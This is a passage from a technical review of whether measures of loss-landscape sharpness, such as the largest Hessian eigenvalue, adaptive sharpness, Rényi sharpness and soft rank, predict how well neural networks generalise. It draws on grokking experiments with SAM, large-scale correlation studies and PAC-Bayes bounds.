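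*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) tested how changing a flatness proxy without changing a network's predictions affects training. Each test started from two copies of a trained network, one with a shift added to its rows that made the proxy 100 times as large but left the predictions identical. Both copies then took one training step with the proxy as a penalty or reward, on the same batch and with the same settings. The 45 pairs came from ten transformers trained on modular addition, ten on modular multiplication, ten fully connected networks on subtraction, ten classifiers on fixed CIFAR-10 features and five complete CIFAR-10 ResNets.

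After one step, the two copies made different predictions in all 45 pairs. In the subtraction networks, they disagreed on 15% to 21% of answers. In the complete ResNets, at least one class probability changed by 0.99 or more. When Opazo subtracted the average row from W before computing the proxy, the copies agreed almost to the limit of numerical precision.

The hundredfold shift is deliberately extreme. In ResNets trained normally, the proxy began only 10% to 12% above its corrected value, and weight decay closed the gap. But rewarding a high proxy creates the shift by itself. The reward makes the average row grow at every step, and the cross-entropy loss doesn't counteract this because the predictions don't change. With Han and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, the average row grows roughly fourfold per epoch while the predictions are near uniform. Their cap then scales down the whole matrix,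 including the differences between rows that distinguish the classes. This would explain how the proxy reached its ceiling.

Opazo also repeated the long CIFAR-10 experiment with five runs. Before the sharpness term was removed, validation accuracy averaged 10.6 points below matched normal runs. It rose by 11.9 points after the term was removed and the optimiser was changed at the same time. The term therefore suppresses generalisation, and the effect is reversible. The evidence that it produces grokking, in which a network memorises first and generalises later, is weaker. Three runs memorised the training set but did not fall ten points behind on test data, the gap Opazo had required in advance. The other two fell that far behind but did not memorise the training set. On modular addition, no run showed the required delay of 3,000 steps, but three had still not generalised after 100,000 steps,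 so their outcome is undecided. Opazo leaves open whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

### Flat networks that never generalise

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, reversed the experiment by using SAM to make networks flatter, and measured λ_max itself. The networks were transformers with one layer (about 227,000 weights) or two (427,000), trained on modular addition with p = 97 or p = 113. Each was trained on 30% of the pairs in a single full batch, using AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001. Harwani ran five seeds without regularisation, with weight decay, with SAM, and with both, and tried nine values of SAM's radius ρ. A run counted as generalised once both training and validation accuracy exceeded 99%.

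None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, nor did any of the 20 without regularisation. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 198 generalised. The table gives λ_max at the end of training, averaged over three seeds. For runs with SAM, it gives the lowest and highest averages across radii.

| Network | No regularisation | SAM alone | Weight decay | Weight decay and SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
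| One layer, p = 113 | 0.0021 | 0.00001–0.0018 | 0.055 | 0.12–66 |
| One layer, p = 97 | 0.0017 | 0.00001–0.0020 | 0.16 | 0.05–6.5 |
| Two layers, p = 113 | 7.0 | 0.0001–0.48 | 59,100 | 1.5–275 |
| Two layers, p = 97 | 4.1 | 0.0001–0.34 | 23,300 | 2.0–189 |

(Harwani's tables leave out the runs with SAM alone at ρ = 1.)

In every row, the flattest networks are among those trained with SAM alone, all of which failed to generalise. Choosing the network with the smallest λ_max would therefore have selected a memorising network each time.

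The two very large values of λ_max need caution. All five two-layer runs with weight decay at p = 113 had reached 99% validation accuracy at some point, but their average at the end was only 88%. Accuracy had therefore fallen in some of them by the time Harwani computed λ_max, so 59,100 doesn't describe a network that generalises well. The runs with weight decay and SAM mostly ended at or near 100%, and in two-layer networks their λ_max overlaps with that of the unregularised runs.

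#### Weight scale and confidence

Weight scale and confidence can both change λ_max without changing any prediction, so either could explain these differences. Harwani also reports λ_max divided by the squared length of the weights, whereas the spherical sharpness of Lyu and colleagues is λ_max multiplied by that squared length. The table shows both measures for the one-layer networks with p = 113, scaled so that the unregularised networks equal 1. The multiplied values are estimates from Harwani's averages.

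| Training | λ_max | Divided by squared length | Multiplied by squared length | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| SAM alone, ρ = 1.25 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 42% |
| Weight decay | 26 | 28 | 24 | 100% |
| Weight decay and SAM, ρ = 1 | 600 | 2,700 | 130 | 100% |

The order is the same in all three columns, so the scale of the weights doesn't explain it. But neither correction removes the effect of confidence. In the one-weight classifier, λ_max fell 43-fold as the margin rose from 2 to 6. Dividing by the squared weight makes the drop 380-fold, and multiplying by it still leaves a fivefold drop. For confident networks, each extra unit of margin cuts the curvature by a factor of about 2.7, so an average margin 3.3 higher would account for the 26-fold difference between the unregularised and the weight-decay networks. The training losses would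 help to settle whether it does, but Harwani's tables don't list them.

The result shows that a very low λ_max does not guarantee generalisation, even when λ_max is corrected for weight scale, but it doesn't show that memorising networks would still be flatter than generalising ones at equal confidence.

Harwani also computed Han and colleagues' proxy. In one-layer networks with p = 113, it averaged 48 without regularisation and 9 with weight decay, which agrees with the fall Han and colleagues saw. With weight decay and SAM at ρ = 0.3, it was 1,730 and validation accuracy was 100%, so a low proxy value is not necessary for generalisation on this task.

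### What an accuracy of 31% measures

With 113 possible answers, a network that had only memorised its training pairs should score about 1% on pairs it had not seen. The unregularised networks scored between 26% and 35%, and many networks trained with SAM alone scored close to 30%.

The likely reason is that a + b equals b + a. If the 30% of pairs used for training are a random sample of ordered pairs, then about 30% of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set. A network that has memorised 5 + 110 and ignores the order of its inputs also gets 110 + 5 right. Lucky guesses on the remaining pairs raise the expected accuracy to just over 30%.

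This explanation conflicts with Harwani's description of the data, in which the split is over unordered pairs. Under that split, no held-out pair would have its mirror image in the training set, so the 30% would have no obvious source. Generalisation would also be harder. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) removed mirrored pairs from a smaller addition task, and test accuracy peaked at 85%. Similarly, in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024), addition networks with 3,000 training pairs failed to grok and ended at 33.5%. The split in Harwani's experiments was therefore probably over ordered pairs.

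It is less clear whether memorising networks usually learn to ignore the order. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes three stages in which a network memorises, then learns symmetries such as this one, and then organises its features around the full rule. Harwani's failed runs could be stuck at the middle stage. But in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113 and found that it did not treat a + b and b + a alike until it grokked. When they added random noise to its inputs, it treated them alike much earlier, and validation accuracy then rose in steps.

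The failed runs had thus probably learned more than a lookup table. Some runs with SAM alone did better. In one-layer networks with p = 113, their average accuracy across radii ranged from 31% to 45%, so SAM may have helped a little below the 99% threshold. But these gains didn't follow λ_max. Accuracy was 43% where λ_max was 0.0008 and 42% where it was about 70 times lower. A cleaner test would score only held-out pairs whose mirror image is also held out.

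### Faster generalisation with SAM

Adding SAM to weight decay made networks generalise sooner. The largest gain was in one-layer networks with p = 97, which took about 11,200 epochs to generalise with weight decay alone and 2,800 when SAM was added at ρ = 1. The best median speed-ups were 4.0 and 3.4 times for the one-layer networks and 2.0 and 1.6 times for the two-layer ones. SAM computes a second gradient at each step, so when speed-ups are measured in computation instead of epochs, the one-layer gains are halved and the two-layer gains disappear.

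Harwani attributes the speed-up to flatness, but the final values of λ_max don't support this. In the one-layer networks, adding SAM to weight decay raised λ_max at 17 of the 18 combinations of radius and p. SAM may have lowered it earlier, around the time the networks started to generalise, but Harwani measured λ_max only at the end.

### Two networks with the same trace

Harwani explains the results with a small network whose weights can be written down by hand. Its inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and uses half the squared error as its loss, so confidence plays no part.

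The memorising version has one hidden unit for each training example, active only on that example. It fits the training set and outputs zero for every other input. The generalising version needs only four units, one for each combination of signs of the first two inputs, and is correct on every input. Both versions have a scale r, which multiplies the weights into each unit and divides the weight out of it. For the same r, both have a Hessian trace of r² + (d + 1)/r².

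With d = 10, r = 1 and 100 training examples, the trace is 12 for both networks, but the squared length of the weights is 9,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the generalising one. Weight decay therefore strongly favours the generalising network, while a penalty on the trace favours neither. The lowest possible trace, with the best r for each network, is also the same. In the setting of Vardhan and colleagues, by contrast, memorising solutions had a higher minimum trace. With inputs limited to 1 and −1, a unit can respond to a single example without large outgoing weights.

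λ_max does tell the two networks apart, but in the wrong direction. In the memorising network, no two examples share a unit, so the trace is spread evenly over 100 eigenvalues and λ_max is 12/100 = 0.12. Harwani gives no value for the generalising network, but a lower bound is easy to find. At least one of its four units serves a quarter of the examples or more, and the gradients of those examples have a common part with a squared length of 4. The curvature along this common part is at least 4 × ¼ = 1. The network that learned the rule is therefore at least eight times as sharp as the one that memorised, and with more training examples the difference grows.

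This undermines Harwani's account of the speed-up. Near a minimum, a common approximation treats SAM as gradient descent on a curvature of λ(1 + γλ) instead of λ, where γ grows with ρ. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, gradient descent can't settle where λ_max exceeds 20, nor SAM where it exceeds 10. A memorising network with a λ_max of 15 is then stable under gradient descent but not under SAM, so SAM leaves it sooner. But at the scale r that gives the memorising network a λ_max of 15, the generalising one has a λ_max above 100, so neither method could settle there. Training could still reach a generalising network at another scale, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

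Weight norm is probably not the whole explanation either. Truong, Truong and colleagues (*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, 2026) stopped a transformer's internal features from concentrating in a few directions, which delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of a normal run, the delay was about 8,300 steps. Another kind of curvature doesn't seem to be the cause either. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) measured how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order. This measure rose 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation, but raising it artificially had no effect.

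### From modular addition to ordinary training

SAM alone fails on modular addition, which shows that a low λ_max is not always enough for generalisation. This is weaker evidence about images or text, because the shifted-valley argument for flatness assumes that test data resemble the training data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the held-out pairs in modular addition are not near the training pairs in any simple sense. Raising a by one always changes the answer, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

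Long delays are also rare in ordinary training. Tan and Huang suggest that data augmentation prevents them because it perturbs the inputs much as their added noise did. Harwani found that SAM with weight decay also sped up training on CIFAR-10, SST-5, MNIST and IMDb reviews, but did not test whether flatness alone would be enough on these datasets. Some of the accuracy thresholds were low, at 60% for MNIST and 54% for IMDb, which has only two classes.

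*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) measured λ_max and the Hessian trace in small fully connected networks that grokked modular addition, and found that how well they tracked the generalisation gap depended on the training settings. It also studied a larger model, GPT-2, which has 124 million weights and was trained from scratch on Wikipedia text with 36 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. With AdamW, models with a higher λ_max tended to have a smaller gap between training and test loss, and the correlation was strong. Confident predictions on the training text could also produce this pattern, since a model that fits that text very closely has both a low λ_max and a large gap.

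## Comparing many trained models

An engineer choosing between trained networks usually has to compare ones that differ in several settings at once, such as learning rate, weight decay and augmentation. λ_max can guide that choice only if it correctly ranks such networks by how well they generalise. Researchers test this by training dozens or thousands of networks, computing a sharpness measure for each and counting how often the sharper of two networks generalises worse.

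### Averages over ten thousand networks

Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and used them to test over 40 measures, including sharpness, weight norms and margins. To keep influential settings such as depth from dominating the result, they computed Kendall's τ only within groups of networks that differed in a single setting, averaged it over the groups for that setting, and then averaged over the settings.

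Sharpness correlated better with generalisation than weight norms or margins did, but not every score was high. Cheng and colleagues quote two measures that combine sharpness with the weight norm in a fixed formula. The one using the average rise in loss under random perturbations had a τ of 0.360, and the one using the worst-case rise had a τ of 0.398. A τ of 0.398 means the measure ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the weight norm made little difference. Neither score is direct evidence about λ_max, because both formulas use perturbations of finite size.

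Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averages hide failures. Suppose a sharpness measure has a τ of 0.6 in four groups of networks and −0.8 in a fifth. The average is 0.32, not far from the scores above, but in the fifth group the measure ranks 90% of pairs wrongly, and picking the sharper network would work better. They proposed judging a measure by its worst setting, and none of the 24 measures they examined passes that test.

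### Adaptive sharpness in larger models

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether sharpness correctly ranks modern networks, particularly transformers, by how well they generalise. They mostly used adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size, so rescaling of single weights could not explain a failure to rank the networks correctly.

Their main measure uses 256 training examples and allows each weight to change by up to a fraction ρ of its own size, for example 0.2%. About 20 steps of gradient ascent find a high loss within these limits, and the measure is the rise in loss, averaged over groups of examples. If the total distance were limited instead of each weight's change, the measure at a minimum would, for small ρ, be proportional to adaptive λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after rescaling by weight size.

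They computed each measure with and without normalised logits, which are an example's logits divided by their standard deviation across classes. Logits of 3, 1 and −1 become about 1.8, 0.6 and −0.6, and so do logits of 6, 2 and −2. With normalised logits, scaling up a network's outputs no longer lowers its sharpness.

The table gives τ between the main measure and test error, which is positive if flatter models did better.

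| Models | Test data | τ, normalised logits | τ, plain logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformers pretrained on a larger ImageNet | ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.10 |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image–text model, tuned on ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The same CLIP models | ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | −0.39 | −0.51 |
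| The same CLIP models | ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| 50 versions of BERT, a language model, tuned on MNLI | MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The same BERT models | HANS, word-overlap cases | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The 56 vision transformers differed in augmentation, weight decay, the learning rate of a final tuning phase, and the use of dropout and stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, a range wide enough to test whether a measure predicts generalisation. Normalised sharpness differed mainly between models with dropout and stochastic depth and those without, and this difference had little relation to test error.

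Whether sharpness predicts generalisation also depends on how sharpness is defined. For these 56 models, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured worst-case and average-case sharpness, at three radii each, with and without normalisation. The twelve values of τ range from −0.55 to 0.46. The best version here, average-case sharpness with normalised logits, gives 0.42 to 0.46, but for the models pretrained on more data it gives −0.25 to −0.11, which is slightly worse than ranking them at random.

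The BERT models are an unusually clean test because they differ only in the random seed, which sets the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples. Differences in training settings therefore can't affect sharpness and test error separately. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, all the models had nearly the same error, so there was little to predict. HANS uses sentence pairs on which shortcuts such as counting shared words fail, and errors on its word-overlap cases ranged from 45% to 95%. Sharpness did not predict which models had lower error there either.

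Sharpness may still predict generalisation despite these results. The ImageNet models were far from fitting their training data, so their worst-case sharpness partly measured the gradient. Adaptive sharpness also doesn't account for the larger mixing symmetry of attention layers, and da Silva and colleagues report a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation in transformers after removing that symmetry.

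### Within one recipe and across recipes

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 to find out whether transformers, large datasets or distance from a minimum caused the failures. They kept only networks with a training error of at most 1%. The networks differed in learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

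Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharper networks had clearly higher test error, but this pattern disappeared when all the ResNets were compared together. At the smallest radius, τ for box-shaped adaptive sharpness was 0.30 with normalised logits and −0.36 without.

Sharpness can rank networks correctly within each training setup and still rank them poorly across setups. Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 10, 20 and 40 and test errors of 5.0%, 5.3% and 5.8%. Three others, trained with augmentation, have sharpness 50, 100 and 200 and errors of 3.5%, 3.8% and 4.2%. Kendall's τ between sharpness and error is 1 within each group. But every augmented network is sharper and has lower error than every unaugmented one. This gives nine disagreeing pairs and six agreeing ones, so τ over all six networks is −0.2. Choosing networks with low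 sharpness would help to tune the learning rate within either group, but it would favour training without augmentation.

For the vision transformers, the correlation was weak or negative even within a group. Without normalisation, τ across all the transformers was −0.68 at the smallest radius, and networks with the same test error could differ tenfold in sharpness.

Another measure in this experiment is the worst rise in loss within an ordinary distance ρ, with no rescaling or normalisation. It is similar to plain λ_max, and should be most similar at the smallest ρ. Across four values of ρ, its τ was between 0.17 and 0.25 for ResNets and between −0.59 and −0.12 for vision transformers. The lowest value, −0.59, came from the smallest ρ.

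### Sharper models under distribution shift

Among the fine-tuned CLIP models, sharpness barely predicted error on ImageNet itself, but the sharper models did better on drawings and misleading photographs. The usual argument for flatness is about a shifted loss, so in theory the flatter models should have coped better with test data that differ from the training data.

Andriushchenko and colleagues trace this to the learning rate. A high learning rate in fine-tuning leads to a flatter solution, as it often does in training from scratch. It also changes the features that CLIP learned from a much larger and more varied dataset, which help with unfamiliar images. A low learning rate keeps those features and ends at a sharper solution. In this collection, sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate, so it predicts test error only to the extent that the learning rate does, and flatter models tend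 to have lower test error only if higher learning rates reduce it.

The learning rate may also account for some of the positive results. Like the learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay all change the amount of noise in SGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that many studies of sharpness vary these settings. Such a study may in effect vary only the amount of SGD noise, and a measure that tracks this noise will then look like a general predictor.

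They also show that no single sharpness measure could work for all data, using a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. When the two weights in each product have equal size, λ_max is proportional to the largest absolute coefficient and the Hessian trace to the sum of the absolute coefficients. Suppose two solutions both fit the training data, one with coefficients 1, 0, 0, 0 and the other with 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. The first has twice the λ_max of the second but half the trace.

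If only a few inputs matter, the first solution is the better guess, and λ_max ranks the two wrongly. λ_max ranks them correctly, and the trace wrongly, when all inputs matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such models on data where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. A rescaled trace predicted test loss well (τ of about 0.8), while the rescaled λ_max could order the models the opposite way to the trace.

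### Counting contradictions

Jiang and colleagues used fixed formulas to test the idea that sharpness matters only together with the complexity of the network, with modest success. Cheng and colleagues suspected that combining the two in a formula loses information, so they kept sharpness and complexity as separate numbers. They predict only that a network that is both flatter and less complex than another should have a smaller generalisation gap.

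The contradiction rate measures how often this prediction fails. Take four networks:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 0.28 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 0.30 |
| C | 40 | 4 | 0.25 |
| D | 50 | 6 | 0.50 |

The prediction covers five of the six pairs. It doesn't cover B–C, since C is sharper but B is more complex. Of the five, only A–C contradicts it, because A is flatter and simpler but has the larger gap. The contradiction rate is 1/5, or 20%. Predictions based on sharpness alone cover all six pairs and are wrong for two, A–C and B–C, a rate of 33%.

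The experiments cover twelve combinations of architecture, dataset and optimiser. For each, Cheng and colleagues trained at least 48 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decays and momentum values. They kept only the networks whose training loss was 0.01 or lower, which left 24 to 58 per combination. They used adaptive λ_max, not plain λ_max.

#### λ_max on its own

The table gives the contradiction rate for single measures in eight of the twelve combinations. Guessing would give 50%. The last two columns cover a large-radius version of λ_max and the function norm, which measures complexity.

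| Network and optimiser | Dataset | Adaptive λ_max | Large-radius λ_max | Function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 26.9% | 25.7% |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | CIFAR-10 | 78.9% | 39.0% | 19.7% |
| VGG-13, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 32.8% | 24.1% |
| VGG-13 without normalisation, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 55.6% | 27.8% | 13.1% |
| WideResNet, SGD | CIFAR-100 | 42.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
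| WideResNet without normalisation, SGD | CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 49.1% | 29.1% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 55.3% | 12.0% |
| Vision transformer without normalisation, AdamW | CIFAR-100 | 39.4% | 26.5% | 17.2% |

Adaptive λ_max did worse than random guessing in ten of the twelve combinations, with Kendall's τ ranging from −0.58 to 0.21. When Cheng and colleagues pooled the 152 networks from the four CIFAR-10 architectures trained with SGD, the network with the higher adaptive λ_max had the smaller generalisation gap in 67.0% of pairs.

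Differences in confidence could produce this reversal. In the one-weight classifier, adaptive λ_max is w²p(1 − p), which is 0.089 at a margin of 6 and 0.0009 at a margin of 12. If both classifiers get a test example wrong, the first by a margin of −1 and the second by −2, their losses on it are 1.31 and 2.13. The second classifier then has a λ_max a hundred times lower than the first but a larger gap between test and training loss. Both make the same predictions, so a ranking by test accuracy would place them equal.

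The function norm would rank these two classifiers correctly. To compute it, Cheng and colleagues pass a fixed set of inputs through the network, subtract each input's average logit from its logits, and take the square root of the sum of all the squares. Doubling the logits doubles the function norm, so it partly measures confidence. Its success in the table may therefore reflect how confident the networks' mistakes are more than how many they make.

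#### Sharpness paired with complexity

The next table shows pairs of measures for VGG-13 without normalisation, where the choice of measure mattered a lot. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights.

| Sharpness | Complexity | Contradiction rate | Share of network pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive λ_max | Weight norm | 59.0% | about 13% |
| Large-radius λ_max | Weight norm | 5.6% | about 29% |
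| Adaptive λ_max | Function norm | 5.8% | about 35% |
| Large-radius λ_max | Function norm | 4.3% | about 65% |

The last column follows from the published rates. If two measures used alone are wrong on fractions e₁ and e₂ of all pairs, and their combination has contradiction rate r, they agree on a fraction (1 − e₁ − e₂)/(1 − 2r) of all pairs. For adaptive λ_max and the function norm, this is (1 − 0.556 − 0.131)/(1 − 0.116), or about 0.35.

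The 5.8% error rate applies only to the pairs on which λ_max and the function norm agree, about a third of the total. On the other two thirds, the function norm is right about 83% of the time, compared with 94% when the two agree. λ_max therefore adds some information, but it does not order the networks correctly on its own. These rates do not show that two separate numbers work better than the formulas Jiang and colleagues tested, because a formula has to order every pair, including those on which the two numbers disagree.

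Pooling networks from different sources is the closest test of prediction across setups. Over the four CIFAR-10 architectures trained with SGD, adaptive λ_max had a contradiction rate of 62.3% with the weight norm and 4.1% with the function norm. With 309 networks from both optimisers, the rates were 63.5% and 11.6%. The contradiction rate therefore depends mostly on the complexity measure, as it does when each measure is used alone. In the SGD pool, the function norm alone had a contradiction rate of 12.0% and made a prediction for every pair.

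### Probing further from the solution

λ_max describes the loss very close to the trained weights, and the large-radius version looks much further away. For a direction v of length 1, it moves each weight by σ times its own size times its component of v, first one way and then the other. The measure is

[L(w + σ|w|v) + L(w − σ|w|v) − 2L(w)]/σ²,

maximised over v. The slope of the loss cancels because the two steps are opposite, and as σ shrinks to zero the measure approaches adaptive λ_max. Cheng and colleagues used σ = 0.5 for their main results. They do the same for the Hessian trace, where each weight moves at random, typically by about half its size.

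The larger radius lowered the contradiction rate for sharpness alone in all twelve combinations. The choice of radius mattered much more than the choice between λ_max and the trace. When sharpness was paired with the weight norm in VGG-13 without normalisation, moving from the ordinary to the large-radius measure lowered the rate from 61.0% to 3.0% for the trace and from 59.0% to 5.6% for λ_max.

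Cheng and colleagues don't establish why a larger radius helps, but it may make the measure less sensitive to the network's confidence. A large step can move a confident network to weights where its predictions are uncertain again. In the one-weight classifier, raising the margin from 6 to 12 lowers adaptive λ_max a hundredfold but the large-radius version only about eighteenfold.

These results support a different kind of sharpness from the one in the classical argument. Weights that have changed by half their size are no longer near the solution, and a quadratic approximation gives little information about the loss there. Even large-radius λ_max did slightly worse than guessing for the vision transformer with normalisation, at 55.3%.

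Generalisation in WideResNet without normalisation remained unexplained. Adaptive λ_max had a contradiction rate of 54.4% with the weight norm and 31.1% with the function norm, and the large radius gave 41.4% and 31.5%. The best of the sixteen pairs had a rate of 27.7%, only slightly lower than the 29.1% for the function norm alone. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would help or whether generalisation in these networks depends on something other than sharpness and complexity.

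### Two proposed successors to λ_max

Other researchers replace λ_max with a summary of all the Hessian's eigenvalues. Two recent papers each report high correlations between their summary and the generalisation gap, but the two summaries can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

#### Rényi sharpness

*Rényi Sharpness* starts from the view that an uneven spectrum is bad for generalisation, because it means that a few directions are much steeper than the rest. To measure unevenness, it divides each Hessian eigenvalue by their sum, which turns the eigenvalues into shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The Rényi entropy of order α is

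log(p₁^α + p₂^α + …)/(1 − α),

and Rényi sharpness is minus this number. It is 0, its highest value, if one eigenvalue holds the whole sum. If 1,000 eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is −log 1,000, about −6.9.

Rényi sharpness depends only on each eigenvalue's share of the total, so multiplying all the eigenvalues by 1,000 does not change it. A layer's Rényi sharpness therefore stays the same when its weights grow and another layer's shrink to compensate. The effect of growing confidence also partly cancels out, since it shrinks much of the Hessian together. But the measure no longer reflects how sharply the loss curves. In the earlier example, the network with a thousand eigenvalues of 10 counts as flatter by this measure than the network with only one, although its trace is a thousand times as large.

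The experiments use six collections of networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, both ResNets on CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet. The networks in each collection differ in learning rate, optimiser and weight decay. Across the collections, τ between the whole network's Rényi sharpness and the gap in loss ranged from 0.48 to 0.83, and many single layers gave higher values. For the Hessian trace, τ ranged from −0.76 to 0.01 on the same networks. The comparison does not include λ_max.

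These figures are probably too high, because the plots use the order α that gave the highest correlation. Someone choosing between new networks would have to fix α in advance. The paper recommends 0.5 or 1.5 depending on the shape of the spectrum, and this rule matched the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. The paper also searched over 13 radii for ordinary and adaptive sharpness, which gave these competing measures some of the same advantage. Every comparison is within one architecture and dataset, so the results don't test prediction across architectures.

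Eigen-SAM beat plain SAM in every comparison by Luo and colleagues. In *Rényi Sharpness*, with five runs per method, it tied with plain SAM in one of six comparisons and had lower accuracy in the other five. Most of the differences are small, but a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 reached 83.6% with SAM and 82.8% with Eigen-SAM. Luo and colleagues also measured 82.8% for Eigen-SAM but only 82.0% for SAM, so a weak baseline probably explains at least part of their result. This removes much of the best evidence that lowering λ_max itself improves accuracy.

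A training penalty based on Rényi sharpness reached 83.7% on the same network, barely above SAM. The penalty uses gradients as a rough approximation of the Hessian.

#### Soft rank

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose counting the directions in which the loss is steep compared with the pull of weight decay. Their soft rank is the sum over all Hessian eigenvalues λᵢ of

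λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ),

where γ is the weight-decay coefficient. With γ = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 10 counts as 0.999, one of 0.01 as 0.5, and one of 0.0001 as 0.01. An eigenvalue of 1,000 counts hardly more than one of 10, so λ_max has almost no influence on the total.

The network with a single eigenvalue of 10 has a soft rank of about 1, and the one with a thousand such eigenvalues has a soft rank of about 999. Soft rank therefore rates the second network as far sharper, while Rényi sharpness rates it as flatter. They cannot both be right about such a pair, and no published comparison tests them on the same networks.

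Shoham and colleagues derive the soft rank from a classical result on the expected generalisation gap. If a network is calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match how often it is right, and some further assumptions hold, the expected gap is roughly the soft rank divided by the number of training examples. A soft rank of 1,000 with 20,000 examples would give an expected gap of about 0.05.

The experiments used two small fully connected networks and a three-layer convolutional network, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They used the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian, which it usually approximates closely. The table gives τ between each measure, computed on the training data, and the generalisation gap.

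| Measure | τ |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Soft rank from a faster approximation of the matrix | 0.78 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

This is one of the few studies that tested the unrescaled largest eigenvalue across architectures and datasets. A τ of 0.08 means that the eigenvalue ordered 54% of pairs correctly.

The 0.84 for soft rank is harder to interpret because γ appears in the formula and also varies by a factor of ten million in the experiment. If a network has a thousand eigenvalues of 0.01, its soft rank is 990 at γ = 0.0001 and 10 at γ = 1. Stronger weight decay usually narrows the generalisation gap too, so the soft rank could order these networks well even if the eigenvalues added nothing. With 5,000 training examples, the largest γ is 20, which probably drives nearly all the weights to zero. A network like that has learned almost nothing, so it has almost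 no gap. The comparison omits the obvious baseline of ranking the networks by γ alone.

The networks are also tiny, with 70 units in each hidden layer of the fully connected ones, and the images are greyscale and 7 × 7 pixels, which keeps the matrices small enough to compute. Shoham and colleagues found that the correlation weakened as networks overfitted more, since overfitted networks are far from calibrated. Large image classifiers that fit every training example are usually overfitted in this way.

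## What can be proved about sharpness and test error

The results of comparing trained networks depend on which networks researchers train. A theorem can cover every network of a given kind, but it needs assumptions about the architecture and the data, and most theorems about λ_max concern networks with one hidden layer. In some settings, a low λ_max provably limits the generalisation gap, but in others a network can memorise pure noise with almost the lowest λ_max possible.

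### Random noise in the weights

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") turn flatness into a guarantee about test loss. They apply to noisy copies of a trained network, which add an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ² to every weight. At a minimum, each Hessian eigenvalue λ adds σ²λ/2 to the average training loss of these copies, so the noise raises the loss by about σ²/2 times the Hessian trace. For a loss between 0 and 1, n training examples and weights w, the average test loss of the noisy copies is, with high probability, at most about

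training loss + σ² × trace/2 + ‖w‖/(2σ√n).

The last term accounts for choosing the weights after seeing the data. The bound compares the trained weights with random weights centred on zero with variance σ², a distribution that doesn't depend on the data. The two differ by about ‖w‖²/(2σ²) units of information. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument for flat minima has the same logic.

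More noise raises the second term and lowers the third. At the best σ, the two add up to

3 × (trace × ‖w‖²/(32n))^(1/3).

Consider again two networks with a million weights and a λ_max of 10, one with a trace of 10 and the other with a trace of 10,000. Suppose both weight vectors have length 10 and both networks were trained on 50,000 examples. The bound then adds 0.26 to the first network's training loss and 2.6 to the second's. Someone who knows only λ_max has to allow for the largest possible trace, which is dλ_max for d weights, or 10 million here. The bound then adds 26, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. Reducing that to 0.26 would take a million times as many examples.

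Even the 0.26 is optimistic. The best σ for the first network is 0.13, and noise of that size in a million weights moves the weight vector by about 130, thirteen times its length. The trace at the minimum is a poor guide to the loss that far away, so a usable bound has to measure the loss under noise directly. The guarantee is also for the noisy copies, and it extends to the trained network only if we assume that noise doesn't lower the test loss.

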